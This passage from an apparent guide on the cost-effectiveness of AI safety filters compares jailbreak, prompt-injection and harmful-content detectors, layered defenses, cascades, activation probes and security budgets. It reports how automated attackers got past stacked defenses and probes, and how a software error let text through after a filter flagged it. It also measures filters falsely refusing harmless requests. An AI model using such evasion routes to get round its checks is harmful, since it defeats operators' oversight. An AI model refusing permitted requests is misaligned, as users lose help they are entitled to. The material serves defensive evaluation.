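Average cost per catch is an incremental ratio that compares each filter with no filter. *Optimization of Elderly Influenza and Pneumococcal Immunization Programs in Beijing, China* warns against comparing every option with the same baseline when the buyer can choose only one option.

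A composite score can also mislead if its weights don't suit the deployment. *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, a project page from the French AI safety center CeSIA, describes its benchmark's leaderboard, which by default gives equal weight to detection, false positives, delay and cost. Users can and should change these weights, because an overnight review of stored documents can tolerate delays that would be too long for a live chat.

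### How batching changes the order

Waibl and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard in batches of 512 prompts on a cheaper graphics processor. This cut its compute cost from $129 to about $4 per million prompts, making it cheaper than both ministral-3b and gpt-oss-120b, with better detection and fewer false positives.

Qwen3Guard was also the fastest of the three, but only when it checked one prompt at a time, taking 0.19 seconds compared with 0.43 for ministral-3b and 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b. A full batch of 512 takes about 5.3 seconds, which is fine for offline work but too slow for live chat. If a batch of eight took 0.3 seconds on the original processor, which costs $2.39 an hour, checking a million prompts would cost about $25. With enough traffic to fill those batches, Qwen3Guard would beat the other two on all four measures.

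The $4 cost also holds only if the processor is never idle. It can check a million prompts in under three hours, but an operator that rents it all month at $1.50 an hour pays about $1,095. That operator would need to check about 38 million prompts a month to get below ministral-3b's $29 per million.

In an earlier abstract, Waibl and colleagues described specialized filters as about ten times cheaper than general models for content moderation. In the revised paper, they conclude that cost depends more on how the operator runs a system than on the type of system. An operator should therefore calculate cost ratios from its own expected traffic.

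With batching, a smaller version of Qwen3Guard costs even less, about $0.80 per million prompts, and catches 9,270 of the 10,000 harmful prompts. The larger version catches 220 more for about $3.50 extra, or less than two cents per additional catch. The smaller version makes sense only if an operator has very little computing capacity.

### Adding false refusals and waiting time

Compute is the smallest part of the cost. Ministral-3b flagged 1.7% of harmless prompts, which would be 16,830 of the 990,000 in this example. The rate for gpt-oss-120b was 0.3%, or 2,970 prompts, and Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 in the test. The table uses the earlier assumptions of $4 per false refusal and $30 per hour of waiting, and assumes that each check finishes before the protected model starts.

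| Filter | Compute, unbatched | False refusals | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ministral-3b | $29 | $67,320 | $3,583 | $70,932 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $64 | $11,880 | $6,000 | $17,944 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | $129 | $0 | $1,583 | $1,712 |

Qwen3Guard has the highest compute cost but by far the lowest total cost, and it also catches the most, so the operator can choose it over both alternatives without comparing ratios. The result hardly depends on the assumed $4. Even without counting the waiting time, Qwen3Guard's extra $100 of compute over ministral-3b is worth paying if a false refusal costs more than 0.6 cents.

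A free service can be the most expensive choice because of its false refusals. The team used the commercial detector Lakera Guard on a free tier, and it flagged 20.3% of harmless prompts. In this example, that rate would produce about 201,000 false refusals, costing roughly $804,000.

A leaderboard sorted by detection rate can mislead. When checking the model's answers instead of users' prompts, ministral-3b ranked first, detecting 96.1% of harmful answers to Qwen3Guard's 95.8%. But it also flagged 6.9% of harmless answers, while Qwen3Guard again flagged none. In a million answers with 1% harmful, choosing ministral-3b over Qwen3Guard would catch 30 more harmful answers and block about 68,300 more harmless ones, or nearly 2,300 for each additional catch.

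### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

| Task and system | Detection | False positives | Delay | Compute cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks: Lakera Guard (dedicated) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Jailbreaks: GPT-5.2 (general) | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| Jailbreaks: gpt-oss-120b (general) | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |
| Jailbreaks: GPT-5-mini (general) | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |
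| Injection: Lakera Guard (dedicated) | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Injection: PIGuard (dedicated) | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.02 |
| Injection: gpt-oss-120b (general) | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |

The jailbreak false-positive rates were measured on harmless requests in jailbreak-like disguises, such as an innocent question inside a role-play. Few ordinary users write this way, so the rates don't apply to all of an operator's harmless traffic. Dedicated detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general models, which shows that the detectors often react to the disguise instead of the request.

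Among the three general models in the table, the ratios rise with cost, so all three stay in the ranking. If a million prompts include 10,000 jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b catches 670 more than GPT-5-mini for about $31 more, or five cents per additional jailbreak caught. GPT-5.2 catches another 230 for about $913 more, or $4 each. These figures leave out false refusals and waiting time, and GPT-5-mini has the fewest false positives of the three.

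For prompt injection, the main choice is between Lakera Guard and PIGuard, a small free detector that an operator can run itself. Lakera Guard's detection rate is 3.5 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance, and its false-positive rate is 14.1 points higher. It therefore adds about 0.25 points of detection for each added point of false positives. The retailer from the earlier examples needs at least 1.5 points of detection for each point of false positives when it screens customers' files, so PIGuard is the better choice if these rates hold on those files.

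A detector's false alarm rate may not hold for other kinds of documents. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven injection detectors on legal contracts, which are full of legitimate commands. PIGuard flagged 8.6% of the clean contracts in one collection and 12% in another. These rates may be high partly because the contracts are long and the test flagged a whole contract if any passage looked suspicious. At 0.3% per passage, a contract with 30 passages would have an 8.6% chance of a false alarm if the flags were independent. An operator must therefore convert rates per passage and rates per document to the same unit before ranking detectors.

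A list of five simple text patterns caught only 22% of the attacks but almost never flagged a clean contract, and none of the eleven detectors caught more attacks without also flagging more clean contracts. General models did much better. With a prompt written for this task, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged no clean contracts and gave every contract with an unauthorized instruction a higher score than its clean version. Heimann and colleagues work for a contract-review company and planted the attacks themselves, so the exact rates may differ in practice. Still, their results suggest that BELLS-O underrates general models on prompt injection. Waibl and colleagues asked those models whether a text was harmful, and a model can correctly answer no when an injection asks only for something trivial.

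The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy in content moderation. A longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on incoming prompts from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. An operator considering a general model should try several instructions before ranking it.

### How certain the order is

The three filters in the example differ only slightly in detection. The gap between Qwen3Guard and ministral-3b was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% range from 0.4 to 3.4. After Waibl and colleagues corrected for making ten comparisons, neither this gap nor the one between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b was statistically significant. The extra $100 for Qwen3Guard could therefore buy anywhere from 41 to 341 additional catches, at $0.29 to $2.44 each. The evidence that gpt-oss-120b catches more than ministral-3b is even weaker. It might catch fewer, which would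 make ministral-3b better on both cost and detection.

False positives affect the final ranking more, and the evidence for them is weaker. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, it would produce 12,870 false refusals per million prompts, costing about $51,500. Ministral-3b flagged five of the 300, or 1.7%, and its true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.8%. A paired test comparing the two gives a p-value of 0.06, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

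The mix of harmful requests can also reverse the ranking. BELLS-O gives its 11 categories equal weight, but few operators face equal amounts of each. On privacy violations such as stalking, gpt-oss-120b caught 98%, Qwen3Guard 93% and ministral-3b 80%. If all 10,000 harmful prompts were of this kind, gpt-oss-120b would catch 1,820 more than ministral-3b for $35, or about two cents each. It would also catch more than unbatched Qwen3Guard at a lower compute cost, so gpt-oss-120b, which dropped out earlier, would become the best of the three on these two measures.

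The way researchers build a test can favor particular systems. In the team's first run, ministral-3b scored a suspiciously high 97%, and a related Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After the team paraphrased those prompts, the score fell to 94%, a drop larger than the gaps between the three leading filters. Rankings also differ between tests. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) rated LlamaGuard and OpenAI's moderation service the most cost-effective filters it tested, but in BELLS-O, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's service caught only 70% and 74% of harmful prompts.

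BELLS-O used no live traffic. Its moderation prompts are short, almost all in English, and either clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so borderline requests would probably cause more false positives. Its attacks don't build up over several messages or change after a filter blocks them, and it tested the filters without a model behind them to protect.

A defense's performance can also change after purchase. Over about six months, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on incoming prompts rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because of a vendor update. GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by 4.3 percentage points for reasons the team couldn't identify.

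An operator can reduce much of this uncertainty by running the leading candidates on 3,000 of its own harmless prompts. Checking them with unbatched Qwen3Guard would cost about 40 cents in compute. If Qwen3Guard flagged none, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would fall from 1.3% to about 0.13%, or roughly 1,300 false refusals per million harmless prompts. At its measured rate, Ministral-3b would flag about 51 of the 3,000, enough to show a clear difference between the two.

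## Estimating what a second defense adds

The ranking method is for choosing one filter from several that do the same job. An operator that already has a filter needs a different estimate, because a second filter adds security only by stopping attacks that the first one misses. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks could together miss anywhere from none to 10%.

### When two filters miss the same attacks

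If the two filters' errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the joint miss rate is higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

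The difference can determine whether the second filter is worth buying. The online retailer receives 40 files with hidden instructions a year, and each one that gets past its filter costs $6,800 on average. A first filter that misses 10% leaves an annual loss of $27,200. A second filter with the same miss rate would avoid $24,480 of that if its errors were independent of the first's, but only $12,240 if the correlation were 0.5. At $15,000 a year, the second filter would pay for itself only if the errors were independent.

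Filters can miss the same attacks even if their designs have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose each of two filters misses 2% of easy attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and 82% of hard ones. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both filters miss the same 6.8% of attacks, nearly all of them hard ones. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, differences in how easy each harmful answer was to get from the unprotected model explained 71% of the average correlation between defenses on one model and 34% on another.

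### Measuring the overlap

An operator can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same attacks, using ones that would succeed if nothing blocked them. These are invented results for 200 attacks:

| | Second filter catches | Second filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter catches | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| First filter misses | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The joint miss rate is 11 / 200 = 5.5%. The correlation comes from the same four counts:

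ρ = (171 × 11 − 9 × 9) / √(180 × 20 × 180 × 20) = 0.5

The most useful figure for deciding whether to buy the second filter is the share of the first filter's misses that it catches, here 9 of 20, or 45%. With only 20 misses, the true share could plausibly be between 26% and 66%, so the second filter could save the retailer about $7,000 to $18,000 a year. Narrowing the range to about 10 percentage points either way would take roughly 100 misses, and therefore about 1,000 attacks, but the second filter needs to check only the misses.

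The correlation between two filters' misses is harder to interpret when their miss rates differ. If one filter misses 5% of attacks and the other 20%, the correlation can't exceed 0.46. At that value, the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing, even though 0.46 looks like moderate overlap.

### Choosing a different kind of check

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a check should have blocked. Four of the checks were language models that read each proposed action, and one was a set of 174 text-matching rules. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of the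 models both missed 1.3%, about the rate expected if their errors were independent.

Buying the second model from a different company made little difference, because models from different companies shared about as many misses as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that this happens more often with more accurate models.

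A check's own miss rate poorly predicted how much it added. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any three of the models had jointly missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own but caught a few of the models' joint misses. Claude Code's human testers added much less to the automated check than you would expect from their own catch rate.

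How testers count requests for human review can also change the result. One model asked for review of 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. An operator with nobody to handle the requests should count them as misses.

Yang's results support pairing rules with a model, but they don't show that the two are always close to independent. On another research team's set of actions, the rules and models were only about midway between independence and complete overlap. The rules also missed 53% of a separate set of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for. No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

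### Blocking on either flag or on both

An operator with two filters also has to decide what happens when they disagree. Blocking an item if either filter flags it reduces misses but adds false refusals, and blocking only if both flag it does the reverse. The table assumes that each filter misses 10% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless items, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two filters' errors of each kind.

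| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless items blocked | Yearly cost for files | Yearly cost for refund claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 2% | $35,200 | $7,900 |
| Block if either flags | 5.5% | 3.0% | $26,900 | $8,400 |
| Block only if both flag | 14.5% | 1.0% | $43,500 | $7,400 |

The costs cover only misses and false refusals, not the price of the filters. They are based on the retailer's earlier figures for its 100,000 files a year and an assumed 60,000 refund claims, 6,000 of them fraudulent. A missed file attack costs far more than a $4 false refusal, so the retailer should block a file if either filter flags it. A missed fraud attempt costs only $6, so it is cheaper to block a refund claim only if both filters flag it. Even then, a second filter for refund claims saves only about $500 a year.

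Correlation between filters affects missed attacks and false alarms differently. If both filters wrongly flag the same harmless items, blocking on either flag adds fewer refusals. The ideal second filter catches attacks the first one misses and raises the same false alarms.

### Attacking the assembled system

Measuring overlap on a fixed set of attacks can still overstate what a second defense adds, because attackers can search for an attack that passes both. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven defenses around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and let automated attackers search for ways through. One defense, a guard model (a language model trained to classify harmful text), cut attack success from 74% to 3%. All seven together cut it to 2.3%.

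Without the guard model, the best of the other six defenses let through 65% of attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of the six separately, 47% of harmful requests got past every one, so the predicted success rate against all six together was 47%. The actual rate was 57%, which means that combining the defenses gave less than half the predicted improvement over the best single defense. They also tested four pairs of defenses, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

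Chance probably explains part of the gap between prediction and result. Two runs of the same search against the unprotected model correlated at only 0.62, so a defense appeared to block some requests that the search had failed to solve by chance. Requiring success in six separate searches therefore makes a stack look stronger than it is.

False refusals were also worse than the separate tests predicted. The seven defenses together refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The separate tests had predicted 60%, the share that at least one defense refused when tested alone. The guard model alone refused 26%. Some defenses change the prompt or the instructions before the model answers, which caused refusals that no single defense had produced. The full stack refused 57 more of every 100 such prompts than the guard model alone, and the security gain was too small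 to distinguish from chance.

The guard model's own result depended on the attack. A second automated attacker got through 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, with about a thirtieth as many attempts. An operator can use shared test items to choose a promising pair of defenses, but before relying on the estimate, it should have adaptive testers attack the pair as deployed, using more than one method.

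### Routes that a defense leaves open

Some defenses save more together than the sum of what each saves alone. Suppose hidden instructions can reach the retailer's agent through attached files or web pages, and attackers switch freely between the two. A filter that stops 90% of attacks on one route saves nothing, because attackers use the other. Two such filters, one on each route, would save 90% of the $272,000 expected loss, or $244,800 a year. If the retailer tested each filter alone, it would reject both. It should treat the pair as a single option and compare the $244,800 with the cost of both filters.

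The same logic applies to mistakes in the surrounding software. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one participant seemed to have defeated Anthropic's filters completely. The filters had flagged the answer, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. A third filter would not have helped, because the same error would have let text through after its flags too.

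### What a cascade costs

Running two checks on everything means paying for both. A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious items to a costlier one. Its average cost per item is:

C = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages, and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 times as much as checking everything with the second stage. The first stage makes up 77% of that cost. Halving the first stage's cost would save more than three times as much as halving the share it passes on.

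The cascade is cheaper than the second stage alone when f is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 67% in this example. Attackers could raise the cost by sending many suspicious requests. If the first stage passed on every request, the cascade would cost 133% as much as the second stage alone.

In most cascades, the second stage makes the final decision, so the system blocks an item only if both stages flag it. This keeps false refusals low, but the cascade can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. The operator should therefore set a low threshold for the first stage and accept many false alarms there. If the second stage costs $1.05 per 1,000 requests, sending it 20% of a million requests instead of 10% costs another $105. That is worthwhile if it stops one more attack that would cost $6,800, or at least 18 more refund fraud attempts that would cost $6 each.

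A cascade also shortens the average wait. If the stages take 0.2 and 1.25 seconds and 90% of users go through only the first, the average wait is about 0.33 seconds.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of a company adding defenses one at a time. Anthropic trains these filters on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The 2025 system had one filter for requests and another for answers, mainly to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

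Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of testers' prompts against different combinations of defenses. With safety training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the request filter lowered this to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well lowered it to 0.5%. The request filter therefore stopped an additional 120 prompts per 1,000, and the answer filter stopped 15 more. If the two filters had the same price, each additional prompt stopped by the answer filter would cost eight times as much as one stopped by the request filter.

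The prototype that the testers had attacked was far too strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. It cut the success rate of a separate set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%.

### Four versions of the successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The first filters requests and answers separately, as the 2025 system did. Some attacks got past it because the request or the answer looked harmless on its own, so the second system uses one filter that reads the two together. The third is a cascade of two such filters. The fourth replaces the cascade's first stage with an activation probe, which reads the protected model's internal signals.

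Paid outside testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A flaw counts as serious if an attack using it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative compute | Serious flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 (0.0100–0.0320) | 0.073% |
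| One filter for both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.0011–0.0320) | 0.038% |
| Two-filter cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.0029–0.0205) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.0281) | 0.050% |

Replacing the cascade's first stage with a probe cuts compute by a factor of 7.9 in the table, which matches the cost formula's prediction. The original first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses 43% as much compute as the second stage alone. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the system with the probe uses about 5.5% as much as the second stage alone.

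Routing explains only part of the earlier saving. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single filter before it, but a newer filter model and more efficient software account for about a threefold reduction. An operator that copies the design but not the newer model should expect a smaller saving. If the separate filters still added 23.7% to the model's compute, the final system would add about 0.8%.

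The ranking on robustness is much less certain because all four intervals overlap. Testers found 14 flaws in the first and last systems combined. If the two were equally robust, testers would still have about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the last system, because it received fewer attempts. Even if the measured rates were exactly right, testers would need roughly a million attempts on each system to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

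The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea. The conditions also changed between tests. The filters protected different Claude models, the maximum reward rose to $35,000, and Anthropic replaced half of the questions before testing the last two systems. Expert testers outside the reward program found attacks on the two-filter cascade that worked on all the questions, but the table doesn't count those attacks.

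The probe system also refused slightly more production traffic than the cascade it replaced. The increase of 0.014 percentage points is 140 requests per million, or $560 at $4 each if all of them were harmless. For a model that costs $11 per 1,000 requests, the probe would save about $630 in compute per million requests, again assuming that the separate filters add 23.7%. An operator with these costs would gain very little by switching, but one with a more expensive model could gain much more. The refusal rates come from different periods and models, so the probe may not have caused the increase.

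### How a probe works and why its errors differ

As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers at each of its layers. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of internal numbers, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training on labeled conversations sets w and b. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens during training, so that a single unusual word doesn't trigger a flag.

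A probe needs about 2 × L × d operations per token, where L is the number of layers and d is the number of values it reads from each layer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this at about 377,000 operations for one 27-billion-parameter model. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe's low cost alone would make it a good first stage, but it also adds information. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external filter's scores than two external filters' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with the small external filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two external filters, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

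The probe's and the external filter's scores probably differ because the two use different information. The filter has only the text, which it usually interprets less well than the protected model does. The probe uses the protected model's internal signals, which reflect that model's interpretation. To answer a disguised request usefully, the protected model has to work out what the request means, so its internal signals may contain signs of that meaning even when the wording misleads the filter. Cunningham and colleagues show that the scores differ but don't test this explanation directly.

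When the probe passes a conversation on, the final system bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the filter's score (45%). A strong signal from one can therefore outweigh a weak signal from the other, which would not be possible if both had to flag the conversation separately.

A probe can still fail completely against an attacker who can see its score. Alotaibi and Ahmed's better probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts on Vicuna-7B, but none of the 300 prompts that their automated attacker optimized against the defenses. That probe read a single layer of a small, old model. Outside attackers usually can't see a commercial probe's scores, though they can see which requests it blocks.

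### Other evidence on probes and cascades

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes itself as the first work to combine probes with language model monitors in a cascade. Google DeepMind later developed a two-threshold version for Gemini. The probe allows requests with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. This saves money on obvious attacks, but nothing corrects the probe's most confident mistakes.

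Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, that setting can send at most about 2% of requests to Flash, if those requests are of average length. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

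Their tests also show which attacks a probe can miss. One common design, trained on short texts, missed 88% of attacks inside very long texts. The design they selected missed only 3% of these, but it missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose, compared with 21% for Flash. A cascade catches an attack the probe would miss on its own only if the probe's score is high enough to pass it to the next stage.

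Alfano and colleagues tested a probe for cyber misuse that did better than language models on long agent sessions but worse on single requests when few false alarms were acceptable. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while no language model flagged more than 0.09%. If a language model reviewed only what the probe flagged, it would read very few harmless sessions and could clear most of the false alarms. In the replayed attacks, at least one attack that the probe didn't flag could still reach 16 of 88 harmful goals, down from 77 without the probe.

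Alfano and colleagues also measured how much a probe slows a working system, which a count of operations doesn't show. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of the model's four processors cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first words from 0.29 to 0.39 seconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut output by only 0.6%, but the operator pays for five processors instead of four, so output per processor falls by about 20%. Running the probe on a shared processor is therefore cheaper unless the extra processor can serve several models.

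Installing a probe also takes engineering work. Serving software processes many users' requests in one batch and rearranges them at every step, so the probe has to match each internal signal to the right user. *Undercurrent* (2026), a free software library, handles this matching for operators that run their own models. Operators can have the probe stop an answer or only record a warning, and they can choose whether requests go through when the probe fails. If a cascade lets requests through when its probe fails, neither stage checks them, because the second stage checks only what the probe sends it.

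## Deciding how much to spend in total

The marginal test for a single defense also sets the total budget. Under this stopping rule, an operator keeps adding defenses as long as, for the next one:

expected loss without it − expected loss with it > its full yearly cost

An operator that fixes its security budget in advance, for example at 5% of IT spending, may stop buying defenses while the next one would still save more than it costs, or keep buying them after that is no longer true.

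The operator should also reapply the rule to defenses it already has, because a later purchase can make an earlier one no longer worth its price. Suppose the online retailer pays $20,000 a year for a file filter that avoids $60,000 of loss. The retailer then limits its agent to one customer's record at a time, which makes leaks smaller, so the filter now avoids only $12,000. The retailer should cancel the filter because it costs more than it saves.

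The size of a loss is a poor guide to how much to spend preventing it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* applies the rule in steps of $1 million to a fictional appliance maker with many databases. The table shows four of these databases, each of which would cost the company $100 million if breached. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Saved by 1st million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Spending |
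|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 | $10.0 | $3.3 | $1.7 | $1.0 | $4 |
| 40% | $40 | $30.0 | $5.6 | $1.9 | $0.9 | $3 |
| 60% | $60 | $45.0 | $8.3 | $2.9 | $1.4 | $4 |
| 80% | $80 | $70.0 | $7.0 | $1.7 | $0.6 | $3 |

The company spends more on the database with an expected loss of $20 million than on the one with an expected loss of $80 million. The example assumes that money reduces risk fastest on the most vulnerable databases, so the company runs out of worthwhile improvements on those sooner.

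### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned the stopping rule into a formula by treating security spending as a smooth quantity. Their model has four parts:

- L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one during the period.
- v is the chance that an attempt succeeds under the present defenses, so vL is the expected loss.
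- z is the additional spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after that spending.

One version of the model uses:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

Here α and β describe how productive the spending is. The net benefit is the avoided loss minus the spending:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The best amount, z*, is where one more dollar of spending avoids exactly one dollar of loss. Setting the derivative of the net benefit to zero gives:

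αβvL / (αz* + 1)^(β + 1) = 1

z* = ((αβvL)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1) / α

Suppose v is 0.3 and L is $2 million, so the expected loss is $600,000. If α is 0.00001 and β is 1, spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach and spending $200,000 cuts it to a third. Then αβvL is 6, and z* is (√6 − 1) / 0.00001, or about $145,000, which is 24% of the expected loss. Spending that amount reduces the expected loss to about $245,000, so loss and spending together come to about $390,000, compared with $600,000 if nothing is spent.

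Better defenses can lower the best budget. If spending were ten times as productive, the best amount would fall to about $67,000, because less money would be enough. If it were a tenth as productive, the best amount would be zero. In this version, an operator should spend nothing when αβvL is 1 or less, which here means an expected loss of up to $100,000, so the retailer's $36,000 of refund fraud would not justify any spending at that productivity.

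Gordon and Loeb also tried the formula S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), in which spending has little effect on a system that attackers almost always break. With the same α and L, the best amount to spend is about $164,000 if 30% of attempts succeed and $607,000 if 90% do, but zero if 95% do, because the first dollar would then avoid only 97 cents of loss. An operator in that position should consider a different approach, such as moving valuable data out of the agent's reach.

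### The 37% ceiling

For both formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. With the first formula, the limit is 25% when β is 1 and 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 37% only as β becomes very large.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the ceiling holds more generally, whenever each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. Mathematicians call such a risk curve log-convex. Independent protections produce one if the operator can buy them in small amounts and first buys those with the largest percentage cut in risk per dollar.

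The proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending. The last dollar avoids $1 of loss, so it cuts the remaining loss by a fraction 1/R. Every earlier dollar cut it by at least that fraction, which means the original loss must have been at least:

vL ≥ R × e^(z*/R)

Rearranging gives:

z*/(vL) ≤ (z*/R) × e^(−z*/R) ≤ 1/e

The last step follows because u × e^(−u) is never more than 1/e, whatever the value of u.

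Some defenses for language models seem to meet the proof's condition that each equal increase in spending stops a smaller percentage of the remaining attacks. In Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers, the request filter stopped about 86% of the attacks that got past safety training, and the answer filter stopped 75% of the rest. These results fit the condition if the two filters cost the same.

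Other defenses clearly don't fit. Suppose an agent has ten tools, and each has a separate flaw that causes $60,000 of expected loss and costs $50,000 to fix. Every fix is worthwhile, and all ten together cost $500,000, or 83% of the $600,000 expected loss. The percentage cuts in the remaining risk grow instead of shrinking, from 10% for the first fix to 100% for the last.

Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives a mathematical counterexample on the same principle, in which a certain level of spending eliminates the risk entirely. The best amount to spend could approach 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions, or 100% without one technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve. Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped the assumption that returns diminish from the first dollar.

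Neither side has much data. Willemson notes in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that a Japanese study of email viruses favored the second of Gordon and Loeb's formulas but compared it only with the first. No published estimates of α or β appear to exist for language model defenses.

The ceiling is therefore most useful for questioning a proposed budget. The retailer's three scenarios have a combined expected loss of $338,000, so its ceiling is 37% of that, or about $124,000. If its staff propose spending $200,000, the retailer should ask whether the plan closes a fixed list of flaws, as in the ten-tool example, or overspends. A plan below the ceiling may also overspend, since the best amount may be far lower.

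### When early spending achieves little

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that organizations often buy security in large increments, but they consider a smooth curve a reasonable approximation. The approximation fails badly when a defense does almost nothing until the operator has paid for all of it. For example, the first $50,000 spent on a monitoring program might go toward storing an agent's logs, the next $50,000 toward turning them into alerts, and the third $50,000 toward paying someone to act on the alerts.

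| Yearly spending | Expected loss left | Saved by the last $50,000 | Spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $600,000 | – | $600,000 |
| $50,000 | $590,000 | $10,000 | $640,000 |
| $100,000 | $560,000 | $30,000 | $660,000 |
| $150,000 | $300,000 | $260,000 | $450,000 |
| $200,000 | $220,000 | $80,000 | $420,000 |
| $250,000 | $190,000 | $30,000 | $440,000 |

An operator that evaluates one step at a time would reject the first $50,000 and never reach the best level, $200,000. It should compare the totals in the last column or treat the first three steps as one purchase. In Hausken's version of the model, returns also rise before they fall. The best amount to spend is then zero for systems with low vulnerability, and it jumps to a substantial amount once vulnerability passes a certain point.

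Security certificates can also create spending thresholds. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) models a planned Japanese scheme that gives companies three to five stars for security. In the model, a published rating deters some attackers and brings in customers, but a company that spends slightly too little to earn the next star gets neither benefit. An operator considering a certificate should therefore count the profit from new customers as well as the losses avoided.

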